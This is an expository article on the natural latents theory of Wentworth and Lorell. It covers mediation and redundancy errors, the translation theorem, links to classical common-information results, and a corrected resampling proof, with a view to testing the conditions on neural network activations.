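# Testing the natural latent conditions on neural network activations

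## What the question is and the ideas it needs

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the dependence between several other variables and whose value can be worked out from any one of them. The usual example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Two well-separated portions of the gas are independent once we know the temperature, and either portion alone is enough to measure it. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), developed the idea to explain how minds with different internal workings could share a concept. Trained neural networks are an obvious place to look for natural latents, but applying the definition to them takes some care.

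Suppose a researcher finds that a number inside an image network rises when the photograph shows a red bicycle and falls when the bicycle is blue. Before she can call this number a natural latent, she has to choose the variables it is a latent over, such as small patches of the photograph. She would then compute how much uncertainty about the number remains once a single patch is known, and how well the patches still predict one another once the number is known. Both should be close to zero.

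In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use a bicycle's colour as an example of something that a viewer can read off any one of many small patches. Colour probably does not explain all the dependence between the patches, since neighbouring patches also share the lighting, the camera's focus and the line of the frame. Wentworth and Lorell do not claim that it does. The researcher could also take two blocks of the network's units as her variables, or two photographs of the same bicycle, and the answer might differ with each choice.

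### Measuring dependence in bits

Both quantities come from information theory, and a small example is enough to define them. Half of all bicycles are red and half are blue, and Λ is the colour of a given bicycle. Each photograph of a bicycle has two patches, X1 and X2, which show its colour. Glare flips the colour in each patch one time in ten, independently of the other patch.

*Entropy*, written H(Λ), is the uncertainty about a variable Λ before any observation. It equals −Σ p(λ) log2 p(λ), summed over the possible values of Λ, and is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If bicycles come in two equally likely colours, the entropy of a bicycle's colour is 1 bit. If nine in ten were red, it would be 0.47 bits.

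*Conditional entropy*, H(Λ|X1), is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X1. One patch leaves a 90–10 split between the colours, so 0.47 bits remain. *Mutual information*, I(Λ;X1) = H(Λ) − H(Λ|X1), is how much seeing X1 reduces the uncertainty about Λ, which here is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it can also be measured between the patches. X1 and X2 match in 82% of photographs, so each provides 0.32 bits about the other.

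Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if neither helps to predict the other once the third is known. In symbols, P[X1, X2|Λ] = P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]. The two patches meet this condition because glare strikes each one separately. Someone who knows that the bicycle is red learns nothing about X2 from seeing that X1 looks blue.

*KL divergence* measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. It equals Σ P log2(P/Q), the average number of extra bits per observation needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. For example, if Q treats the two patches as independent coin tosses, it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. The true probabilities are 41% for each matching pair and 9% for each mismatched pair, so the divergence is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information between the patches, because mutual information is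 defined as the divergence between the variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

Wentworth and Lorell measure the two ways a latent can fail to be natural. They measure unexplained dependence by the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and one in which the observables are independent given the latent. In the two-patch world, this error is zero for the colour. They use conditional entropy to measure the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing a single observable. Seeing one patch leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour, out of an original 1 bit. So the colour is not a natural latent over the patches, even though it explains everything they have in common.

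A calculation by Wentworth and Lorell illustrates a small error. Someone takes a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, and flips it 1000 times, then another 1000 times. The median of the first batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is close to one half.

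The post *Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent variable Λ over X by a conditional distribution P[Λ|X], which is a rule for producing a value of Λ from the observables X. Although the word *latent* suggests a hidden physical cause, the theory doesn't require one. The rule may involve chance or be an ordinary function. For many rolls of a die of unknown bias, the rule can randomly draw a bias from those that the rolls make plausible. For a gas, it can compute the average energy from the state of the particles. The researcher's bicycle number is also a latent, since the network computes it from the photograph.

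### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network computes in *layers*. The first layer takes in the pixels and produces a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The number that a single unit produces on a given input is that unit's *activation*, and researchers use the same word for the whole list, treated as a vector. A layer of 512 units gives 512 numbers for each photograph. A *direction* in that layer is a fixed set of 512 weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number for the photograph, such as the bicycle number.

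A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some variable from activations. For example, a researcher might collect a thousand photographs of bicycles, label each one red or blue, and fit a linear rule that predicts the label from the 512 activations. If the rule correctly labels 90% of new photographs and errs equally often on both colours, then the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the colour, by the same arithmetic as before.

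A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats reading a variable from activations and changing the activations to observe the effects as separate tests. A successful probe also does not show whether either natural latent condition holds, because it measures how the activations relate to the colour but not how the patches relate to one another.

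### From natural abstractions to natural latents

The idea started as a hypothesis about minds in general. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. A gear, for example, has a vast number of atoms, but only the gear's angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. He also proposed that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind would learn the same ones. If the hypothesis is right, AI systems will tend to have internal concepts that match human ones, and using those concepts would make it much easier to specify what people want.

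Wentworth regarded this as mainly an empirical claim. His plan included training networks in simulated environments whose abstractions were known, then checking whether the networks had learned them. His long-term goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard format.

The mathematics was not yet developed enough for that. In *Natural Abstractions*, other researchers restated the programme, formally proved several of its theorems, and criticised its progress, research methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth and Lorell themselves thought that a major gap was how to handle approximation. Real systems almost never satisfy an independence condition exactly. Even two distant portions of a gas are only very nearly independent given its temperature and pressure, so a theorem that holds only in the exact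 case does not apply to them. Natural latents, which the pair published at the end of 2023, address this by allowing each condition to fail by some number of bits. The theorems then limit how far the conclusions can fail.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* followed in March 2024 with a plain-language account. The September 2025 paper stated the main result in terms of translation. If two agents make the same predictions about the observables, a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of any latent that the other agent uses to explain the dependence among the observables.

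In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, their yearly research update, Wentworth and Lorell say they worked mostly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024. They look for feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to ordinary physical systems. An early attempt to use natural latents inside an image generator did not work well.

Some readers who commented on *The Plan 2025 Update* were unconvinced. One argued that Wentworth and Lorell had built a general theory from only a handful of examples, and had grouped together things as different as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree". The same reader expected concepts such as love and humour to depend on the architecture of the human mind, in which case a network might have no reason to learn them. Another thought the work had clarified "some extremely toy cases" but had not addressed most of what matters about concepts. Measurements on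 trained networks could make the research look more or less promising, but so far the argument has relied mostly on examples from physics and probability.

### Why trained networks look like a test bed

A researcher can record every activation in a neural network on every input, whereas nobody can record every neuron in a person looking at a bicycle. The researcher can also change any activation and run the same input again. She can train the same architecture from a different random starting point, or a different architecture on the same photographs, and compare the results.

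An experiment in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) illustrates how direct this access is. In image classifiers with many units per layer, the experimenters kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, set the other activations in that layer to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining. For large subsets, the test error scaled as the inverse square root of the number of neurons kept, which the paper presents as a sign that the layer represents its information redundantly. The experiment does not test the natural latent conditions, though its result resembles what they require, because it measured accuracy on labels rather than a conditional entropy and did not test whether the subsets are independent conditional on any variable.

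A positive result could let a researcher match something inside a network to something a person already understands. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post from May 2024, gives an imaginary example. Alice explains a long series of numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network, and his predictions agree with hers. The die's bias is a natural latent between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. Suppose a researcher finds directions in Bob's network such that the two sets of numbers are independent given the activations along those directions, and she can estimate those activations well from either set. Then the activations and the bias must carry approximately the same information. She has matched the activations to a quantity Alice understands, even though the two models may have nothing else in common. Interpretability research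 often aims instead to reduce a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. The post argues that for alignment, this kind of matching is both harder and more valuable.

We have some reason to expect that networks contain structure worth matching. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks*, a 2026 article from an interpretability company, cites studies that found structured representations of numbers, days of the week and months of the year inside language models. Wentworth and Lorell point to the practical success of merging separately trained networks into one, which would be surprising if the networks had learned unrelated internal concepts. This evidence makes shared concepts plausible, but it doesn't measure either error for any particular latent.

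### What the theory takes as given

In the example of Alice's die, the observables are obvious (the first hundred numbers and the next hundred), and her model assigns a probability to every possible series. Wentworth and Lorell assume more generally that the agents agree on a way to divide the world into observables and that the joint distribution is given. A network comes with neither an agreed set of observables nor a joint distribution over them.

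The choice of observables alone can determine whether a natural latent exists. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* compares three flips of a biased coin with a thousand. Three single flips have no natural latent. It would have to be recoverable from any one flip, so it could hold at most that flip's single bit, but the other two flips do not determine how the first one landed. If a thousand flips are split into two sets of 500, the bias is a natural latent because either set gives a good estimate of it. Similarly, in the two-patch world, using three patches per observable instead of one reduces the uncertainty about the colour given one observable from 0.47 bits to 0.14. A network does not come already divided into observables, and pixels, patches, single units, blocks of units and whole layers are all candidates.

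We can write out the distribution for the two-patch world by listing the probability of each of its eight combinations of colour and patches. A real patch of 8 by 8 pixels in ordinary digital colour has more than 10^462 possible values. No collection of photographs is nearly large enough to give a probability for each one, so a researcher has to estimate the errors from samples. It is also unclear whose distribution she should estimate. A classifier gives probabilities for the labels of a photograph but not for the photograph itself, so it has no distribution over patches that could agree with a person's. An image generator does define a distribution over pictures, which she can sample from but generally cannot write down.

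Activations are real numbers, and in an ordinary classifier the photograph determines them completely. An activation's entropy depends on how finely it is rounded. A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has 4 bits of entropy when rounded to 16 levels and 10 bits when rounded to 1024. The uncertainty that remains after seeing one patch also grows, by about one bit each time the rounding step is halved, unless the patch determines the activation exactly. The bicycle number may therefore pass with coarse rounding but fail with fine rounding, even on the same network and photographs.

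## Mediation and redundancy, stated exactly

Mediation and redundancy each have a formula that gives an error in bits, which is zero when the condition holds exactly. Both formulas depend on the choice of observables, the distribution over them and the rounding.

A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables X1, ..., Xn if they are independent given Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a *mediator*. Its error is

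ε_med = D_KL( P[X, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X1|Λ] · ... · P[Xn|Λ] )

The distribution on the right keeps the true relation between Λ and each observable but drops any other link between the observables. With two observables, the error equals the *conditional mutual information* I(X1;X2|Λ), which is the average number of bits that one observable gives about the other when we already know Λ. With more than two observables, the error equals the sum of the separate entropies H(Xi|Λ) minus the joint entropy H(X|Λ). The error then also includes dependence that appears only when we look at three or more observables together.

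A latent is a *redund* if each observable alone determines it. The error for observable Xi is H(Λ|Xi), and ε_red is the largest of these errors. This conditional entropy is also a KL divergence because it equals I(Λ;Λ|Xi), the dependence that remains between Λ and a copy of itself once we know Xi. The mediation and redundancy errors therefore have the same unit, so we can add them in a theorem. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, either exactly or to within stated errors.

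### Looser forms of redundancy

Requiring H(Λ|Xi) to be near zero leaves almost no room for randomness in the latent. This is *deterministic* redundancy. The earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* uses a looser, *stochastic* condition, which requires only that the other observables add almost nothing about Λ once we know Xi. Writing X−i for all the observables except Xi, the stochastic error is I(Λ;X−i|Xi). A simple identity connects it to the deterministic error:

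H(Λ|Xi) = I(Λ;X−i|Xi) + H(Λ|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see every observable. In the two-patch world, one patch leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bicycle's colour and both patches leave 0.26 bits. The stochastic error is the difference, 0.21 bits.

A latent that passes the deterministic test always passes the stochastic one, but the reverse is false. A fresh coin toss, independent of the photograph, has a stochastic error of zero because no patch carries any information about it, but its deterministic error is 1 bit. The bias of a die is a more useful example. It is a real number that no finite series of rolls determines exactly, so its deterministic error is infinite unless we round it, while its stochastic error is finite. Whether a noisy latent that passes the stochastic test always has a deterministic counterpart is a separate question.

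Redundancy also varies in how many observables an observer needs. Under *strong* redundancy, any one observable is enough, as in the formulas above. Under *weak* redundancy, any set of all but one observable is enough, so the errors become H(Λ|X−i) in the deterministic form and I(Λ;Xi|X−i) in the stochastic form. Strong redundancy implies weak redundancy because seeing more observables never increases uncertainty. With only two observables, the two conditions are the same.

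A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* asked how the theory could handle a statistical difference, such as women being nicer than men on average, when meeting one woman and one man reveals almost nothing about it. The reply was that weak redundancy allows this case, because the averages in a large sample barely change when we drop one person. Strong redundancy over individual people would require something closer to a universal rule, which a single person could reveal. According to another reply under the same post, Wentworth and Lorell now mostly look for strong redundancy.

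### Why a mediator determines a redund

The main theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ′ is approximately a function of Λ:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell explain the result by treating Λ as the only route through which X1 and X2 can share information. Since X1 and X2 each determine Λ′, they share the information about Λ′, so Λ must contain it.

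Their proof manipulates diagrams of probability distributions. For two observables, the standard rules of information theory give the same bound in two steps. First, divide the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would not:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because extra knowledge never increases entropy, and H(Λ′|X1) is at most ε_red. Next, bound the remaining term by letting X2 join Λ′:

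I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2,Λ′;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2)

On the right, I(X1;X2|Λ) is the mediation error. The other term cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ given X2, which is again at most ε_red. Adding the three bounds gives the theorem.

The argument uses only two observables. If there are more, any two will do, because the mediation error for a pair is never larger than the error for the whole set. Under weak redundancy, the argument does not work for single observables, since no single observable determines Λ′. The bound in *Natural Latents: The Math* covers that case but grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend first chunking the observables into two or three blocks.

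The stochastic version has a weaker conclusion, that Λ′ gives almost no information about the observables beyond what Λ gives (I(Λ′;X|Λ) is small). It also needs an extra assumption, that Λ and Λ′ are independent given the observables. Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose Λ contains a random bit R that is independent of X, and let Λ′ be 1 if R differs from some bit of X1 and 0 if they are equal. On its own, Λ′ is a fair coin toss, and neither X1 nor X2 gives any information about it, so it passes the stochastic redundancy test. But R and Λ′ together determine the bit of X1.

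*Natural Latents: The Math* removes this problem by *resampling*, which replaces Λ with a new value drawn from P[Λ|X], independently of everything else given X. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables, so its errors are the same, but it is independent of Λ′ given X. The deterministic theorem doesn't need this step, because if the observables determine Λ′, it has no remaining randomness to share with Λ.

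### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent can play either part in the theorem, and each part gives a corollary.

Suppose Λ is natural and M is any other mediator over the same observables. Since Λ is a redund, M determines it up to an error H(Λ|M) of at most the mediation error of M plus twice the redundancy error of Λ. Every mediator therefore contains approximately all the information in Λ, so Λ is the *minimal* mediator. For example, two chunks of a gas are independent given the temperature, and also given the complete history of every particle between them. Anyone who knew that history could calculate the temperature from it.

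If R is any other redund, Λ determines it because Λ is a mediator, with H(R|Λ) at most the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of R. This makes Λ the *maximal* redund. For example, whether the gas is above 50°C is a single bit that can be found from either chunk, and the temperature determines that bit.

If two latents are both exactly natural, each determines the other. They are then *isomorphic*, meaning that they carry the same information under different labels. If they are only approximately natural, each leaves just a few bits or a fraction of a bit of uncertainty about the other, depending on the errors.

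These bounds are useful only when they are well below the entropy of the latent. The bicycle's colour has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits over two patches, so the first corollary limits the uncertainty about the colour, given any exact mediator, to 0.94 bits, which is only slightly below the colour's entropy of 1 bit.

### The bound for two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, the bound is tight enough to be informative. X1 and X2 are two batches of 1000 flips. The coin's bias Λ is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given Λ. The redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch. X1 determines this median exactly, and X2 determines it to within 0.058 bits.

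To calculate that figure, Wentworth and Lorell replace each batch with its number of heads, N1 or N2. Before any flips, N2 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1000. For each value of N2, a standard formula gives the probability of every value of N1. Adding up the probabilities for values of N1 below 500 gives the chance that the first median is tails. A short program then averages the resulting entropy over all values of N2.

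They also check the answer by hand. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up about 6% of the possibilities, and for these the median is close to a fair coin toss. This gives an uncertainty of about 0.06 bits.

With a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. We can halve this bound by keeping the two redundancy errors separate in the proof, because the error for X1 is zero and the sum becomes 0 + 0 + 0.058. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise. Under a normal approximation, the actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is roughly 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large here.

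The median is not itself a natural latent. By the same kind of approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly because both reveal roughly how biased the coin is. Conditioning on the median removes only 0.9 of those bits, leaving about 3 bits of dependence between the batches.

### What two agents can guarantee

The result about translation applies the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. It makes three assumptions:

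- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide some part of the world into observables X1 and X2.
- Their models give the same joint distribution over X1 and X2, although they may disagree about everything else.
- Each agent's latent makes X1 and X2 independent under that agent's own model.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λ^A is a function of Bob's latent Λ^B, whichever mediator Bob uses. By the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if Λ^A is a natural latent.

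One direction follows from the minimality corollary. If Λ^A is natural, then every mediator determines it, including Bob's latent. For the other direction, Bob could choose X1 itself as his latent, since I(X1;X2|X1) = 0 makes X1 a mediator. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so Λ^A must be a function of X1. Bob could also choose X2, so Λ^A must be a function of X2 as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

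The same argument works when some error is allowed. If Alice wants at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent for every possible Bob, then H(Λ^A|X1) and H(Λ^A|X2) must both be at most ε.

The theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee for every Bob without looking inside his model. Her latent may translate into the terms of one particular Bob without being natural. For example, if Bob also uses the colour of the bicycle, his latent determines hers even over two small patches. The theorem must also assume that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, since a latent that always takes the same value is a function of anything Bob could choose.

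With more than two observables, X1 alone may not be a mediator, because X2 and X3 can still depend on each other once we know X1. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* handles this case with two agents who model the same spreadsheet, whose rows are samples and whose columns are features. Bob can take all the columns but one as his latent. This latent is a mediator because only one column remains uncertain once we know it, so the columns can no longer depend on each other. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from any all-but-one set of columns, which is weak redundancy. The argument does not establish strong redundancy for more than two observables.

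The same post describes a weakness called the *tiny mixtures* problem. The theorems can fail badly when the agents' predictions differ by an amount that looks negligible. Small errors in mediation and redundancy do not cause this kind of failure. Alice and Bob could in principle settle a difference in their predictions by experiment, since it concerns what they expect to observe.

### Latents that fail one condition or both

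The two-patch world is small enough to show how each condition fails. X1 and X2 share 0.32 bits of information before we condition on anything. The table gives the errors, in bits, for four latents over X1 and X2.

| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by X1 | Uncertainty left by X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| The bicycle's colour | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
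| Whether the patches match | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A constant latent always passes the redundancy test because its value is known without observing anything. Its mediation error equals the dependence among the observables. If they are nearly independent, the constant is a natural latent, though an uninteresting one. A small mediation error therefore means little unless we also know how dependent the observables are.

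A copy of X1 has the opposite problem. It is a perfect mediator, because X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known, but it can't be estimated well from X2 alone. The pair (X1, X2) is also a mediator, but neither patch alone determines it. Without the redundancy condition, a latent could account for the dependence between two variables simply by copying them.

Whether the patches match is a simple case of *parity*, which is whether a set of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. If the latent is the parity of many independent fair bits, it fails both conditions. It fails even weak redundancy because knowing all the bits but one leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the parity. It fails mediation because the parity and all the bits but one determine the last bit. The mediation error is exactly 1 bit, although the bits are independent before conditioning on the parity. The only natural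 latent over these bits is a constant.

A die's bias is an approximate natural latent over many rolls, but *Natural Latents: The Math* shows that the observed frequencies of the faces fail both conditions when the observables are single rolls. The frequencies fix the exact count of each face, so anyone who knows them and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll. The frequencies may differ from the bias only in their last few digits, but those digits contain information about individual rolls. Sampling a bias from its posterior distribution given the rolls replaces those digits with noise.

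The temperature of a gas comes closest to passing. Wentworth and Lorell expect well-separated chunks to be nearly independent given the temperature, because chaotic motion scrambles the details that might otherwise connect them. But a commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* pointed out that the laws of motion do not erase those details. If one side of the room was warmer an hour ago, the particles can now be in far fewer states than the temperature and pressure alone would allow. With unlimited computing power, one could use this to find more dependence between the chunks. The objection is correct, but it applies to a different distribution from the one Wentworth and Lorell mean. The mediation error depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, and a model that does not track single particles may contain no such dependence.

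The same commenter thought mediation was too strict for everyday concepts. Two people may resemble each other because they are both children, or because they share an ancestry. A latent for "human" that makes all individuals independent would have to describe every such group. Weak redundancy permits this, since leaving out one person hardly changes what we know about the groups. The commenter found the resulting concept ugly and doubted that people mean this by the word. This is a real drawback of the definition, because mediation requires a natural latent to include everything the observables share, whether or not a person would include it in the concept.

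### When an exact natural latent exists

An exact natural latent Λ over two observables X1 and X2 must satisfy Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. The equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) is called a *deterministic constraint* because it always holds. Mediation also requires X1 and X2 to be independent given Λ, the shared value of f1(X1) and f2(X2). Conversely, if X1 and X2 are independent given the shared value of some deterministic constraint, that value is an exact natural latent.

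Suppose each patch can show three shades of red or three shades of blue, and glare changes each patch's shade separately but never turns red into blue. A table of the joint probabilities of X1 and X2 would have two blocks of positive numbers, one for red bicycles and one for blue, and zeros everywhere else. The colour is then an exact natural latent. But if glare turned red into blue even one time in a million, every cell would be positive. Any value of X1 could then occur with any value of X2, so f1 and f2 would have to equal the same constant. Only a constant latent would satisfy redundancy exactly, and it would satisfy mediation only if the patches were independent.

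Péter Gács and János Körner had already studied this structure in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory* 2, 1973). They asked how much two people can extract in common if one sees only X1 and the other sees only X2. The answer comes from linking each value of X1 to every value of X2 that can occur with it. These links divide the values into separate groups, and J is the name of the group that the observed values belong to. Either observable alone determines J, and the *Gács–Körner common information* is its entropy, H(J). In the terms used here, J is the largest exact redund.

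Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, considered every mediator W, meaning every variable such that X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given W. He defined the common information C(X1;X2), now known as *Wyner common information*, as the smallest possible value of I(X1,X2;W). He also showed that C(X1;X2) is the smallest number of shared random bits per draw that two separate machines need to produce outputs distributed almost exactly like many independent draws of the pair (X1, X2).

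Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974 that they published much later, put the two quantities in order:

H(J) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2)

They proved that if either inequality is an equality, then so is the other. This happens when all the correlation between the observables is deterministic, which is exactly when a natural latent exists. Since each observable determines J, we have I(X1;X2) = H(J) + I(X1;X2|J). The last term, the mediation error of J, is zero when the mutual information equals H(J), and J is then a mediator as well as a redund. An exact natural latent exists when the largest redund and the smallest mediator are the same size.

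Wyner and the Gács–Körner side disagreed about which quantity should be called common information. By Ahlswede and Körner's account, Wyner believed he had found the right notion, partly because H(J) depends only on which combinations are impossible, not on the other probabilities. Ahlswede and Körner replied that nothing called common information should exceed the mutual information, as Wyner's quantity generally does. They concluded that asking for the one right notion was meaningless, because the answer depends on who encodes what and who has to decode it. The natural latent conditions require a variable that meets both standards, so there is no need to choose between them, but such a variable often does not exist.

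The original two-patch world has no exact natural latent. Its patches form a doubly symmetric binary source (Tan 2021, *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*), for which the Gács–Körner quantity is zero. The mutual information between the patches is 0.32 bits, and the colour is a mediator that carries 0.74 bits about the pair, so Wyner's quantity is above 0.32 bits and at most 0.74.

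Allowing small errors does not necessarily close this gap. Gács and Körner let the two people see long sequences of independent draws and disagree with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Even then, the people can extract no more than H(J) bits per draw. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof that they can extract nothing in common unless the table of probabilities has the block structure described above. If Alice sees the left patch of each of a thousand different bicycles and Bob sees the right patch of each, they cannot extract even one pair of identical bits, as Tan notes for such sources.

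This result doesn't apply to the coin example because its 1000 flips all come from the same coin. If Alice and Bob each saw a hundred patches of one bicycle instead, each could take the majority colour, and they would almost always agree. The patches would still be independent given the colour, so the colour would be an approximate natural latent over the two sets, with a very small error.

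## Can a noisy latent be replaced by a deterministic one?

For a variable inside a network, the stochastic form of redundancy is easier to measure than the deterministic form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, suggest searching a dataset for three variables such that any two are nearly independent given the third. Each of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two. The test needs three conditional mutual informations, which usually settle to finite values as real-valued activations are rounded more finely, while the conditional entropies in the deterministic form usually keep growing.

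Wentworth and Lorell prove their translation guarantee directly for deterministic natural latents, while the stochastic version needs an extra independence assumption and has a weaker conclusion. If a deterministic natural latent of similar quality existed whenever a stochastic one did, the researcher could test for the stochastic one, which is easier, and still rely on the stronger theorem.

### Keeping the leading digits of a coin's bias

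The two batches of 1000 coin flips show what such a replacement might look like. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, so the mediation error is zero. After the first batch, seeing the second reduces the remaining uncertainty about the bias by about half a bit, because doubling the data narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. The two stochastic redundancy errors are therefore about 0.5 bits each, and the three errors add up to about 1 bit. The deterministic errors are infinite, as they were for the die's bias.

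We can make the latent deterministic, or nearly so, by writing the bias as a binary fraction and keeping only the leading digits. The first digit is 1 if the bias is at least one half. The table gives the deterministic errors in bits, under a normal approximation.

| Digits kept | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by one batch | Total of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
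| 1 | 2.9 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Either batch alone is almost always enough to determine the first digit, but that digit explains little of what the batches share. With five digits the mediation error is nearly zero, but a single batch is often not enough to determine the last digit. Four digits give the lowest total in the table, about 1.6 times the total for the full bias.

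### The bounty and the first proof

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a good replacement always exists. They conjectured that if some latent over two observables satisfies the stochastic conditions to within ε, then some latent satisfies the deterministic conditions to within a small multiple of ε. They would have accepted a factor of two or three.

If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the table of joint probabilities has the block structure described earlier. The latent is then the block's label, possibly with some irrelevant noise attached, and removing the noise leaves a deterministic natural latent. Approximate latents are harder because the table need not have any blocks.

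Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof on 22 August 2025 and closed the bounty, which nobody had claimed. They began by replacing Λ with Λ′, a value drawn at random from P[Λ|X2]. Λ′ is independent of X1 given X2, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. They believed that the other errors had grown by a factor of at most nine.

If a latent's errors cannot all be reduced any further and one of its redundancy errors is exactly zero, any two of its values that can occur with the same value of X2 must predict the same distribution over X1. Merging those two values doesn't increase any of the errors. Once all such values are merged, each value of X2 occurs with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2. This argument shows that a deterministic latent exists, but not how to find it.

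Wentworth and Lorell expected to mostly stop using stochastic latents after this. The proof depended on the factor of nine, which came from a post they had published a day earlier.

### The step that failed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, tried to prove that if both stochastic redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, then those of Λ′ are at most 9ε. This is difficult because KL divergence is not a distance. Small divergences from P to Q and from Q to R do not guarantee a small divergence from P to R.

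The proof was meant to avoid this problem by making all the errors tiny. If we replace Λ with a blank 99% of the time, every redundancy error shrinks to exactly 1% of its old value, so the ratios between errors stay the same. For two distributions that are very close, the KL divergence (in nats) is about twice the squared *Hellinger distance*, Σ(√P − √Q)². Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, so three steps of equal length take us at most three times as far as one step, and squaring the distance gives the factor of nine.

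Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake in October 2025 while studying the proof in the hope of improving its bound. The Hellinger approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for every outcome, and adding blanks doesn't change that ratio. For example, if an outcome has probability z under P and z/100 under Q, its contribution to the KL divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, however small z is.

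A small example shows how resampling itself can fail. Two smoke detectors, X1 and X2, go off together on one day in a million, and each goes off alone on one day in a hundred million. A neighbour phones with probability 1 in 1000 when both go off, and never otherwise. The latent Λ is whether she phones. Either detector alone predicts Λ almost as well as the two together.

If we draw Λ′ from P[Λ|X2], a call can also come on a day when X2 goes off alone. Given only that X1 is silent, the chance of a call is about one in a hundred billion, but given that X2 went off, it is about one in a thousand. Such days are very rare, but the discrepancy is so large that the redundancy error of Λ′ is 19 times that of Λ. If the alarms become ten times rarer, the ratio rises by about 2.3, and it can rise without limit. The theorem assumed that every combination of values was possible, but replacing the zeros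 here with tiny probabilities barely changes the result.

Harwood and Gillen's own counterexample had a ratio above 10, and with Lorell's help they strengthened it until the ratio had no upper bound. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% confident of a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory. That assessment was too pessimistic about the translation theorem, because its proof uses the deterministic conditions from the start and does not use resampling.

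### A different measure of error

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 31 October 2025) repairs the argument by using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to their midpoint, (P + Q)/2. Its square root is a true distance, so the argument from the triangle inequality works without the faulty approximation. Resampling makes one redundancy error zero, and each of the other two errors is at most five times the sum of the original three.

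A commenter on the post explained that the change helps because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. An outcome that is rare before resampling and more common afterwards, such as a call on a day when only X2 goes off, contributes little to the old error but a lot to the new one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence counts a mismatch in both directions.

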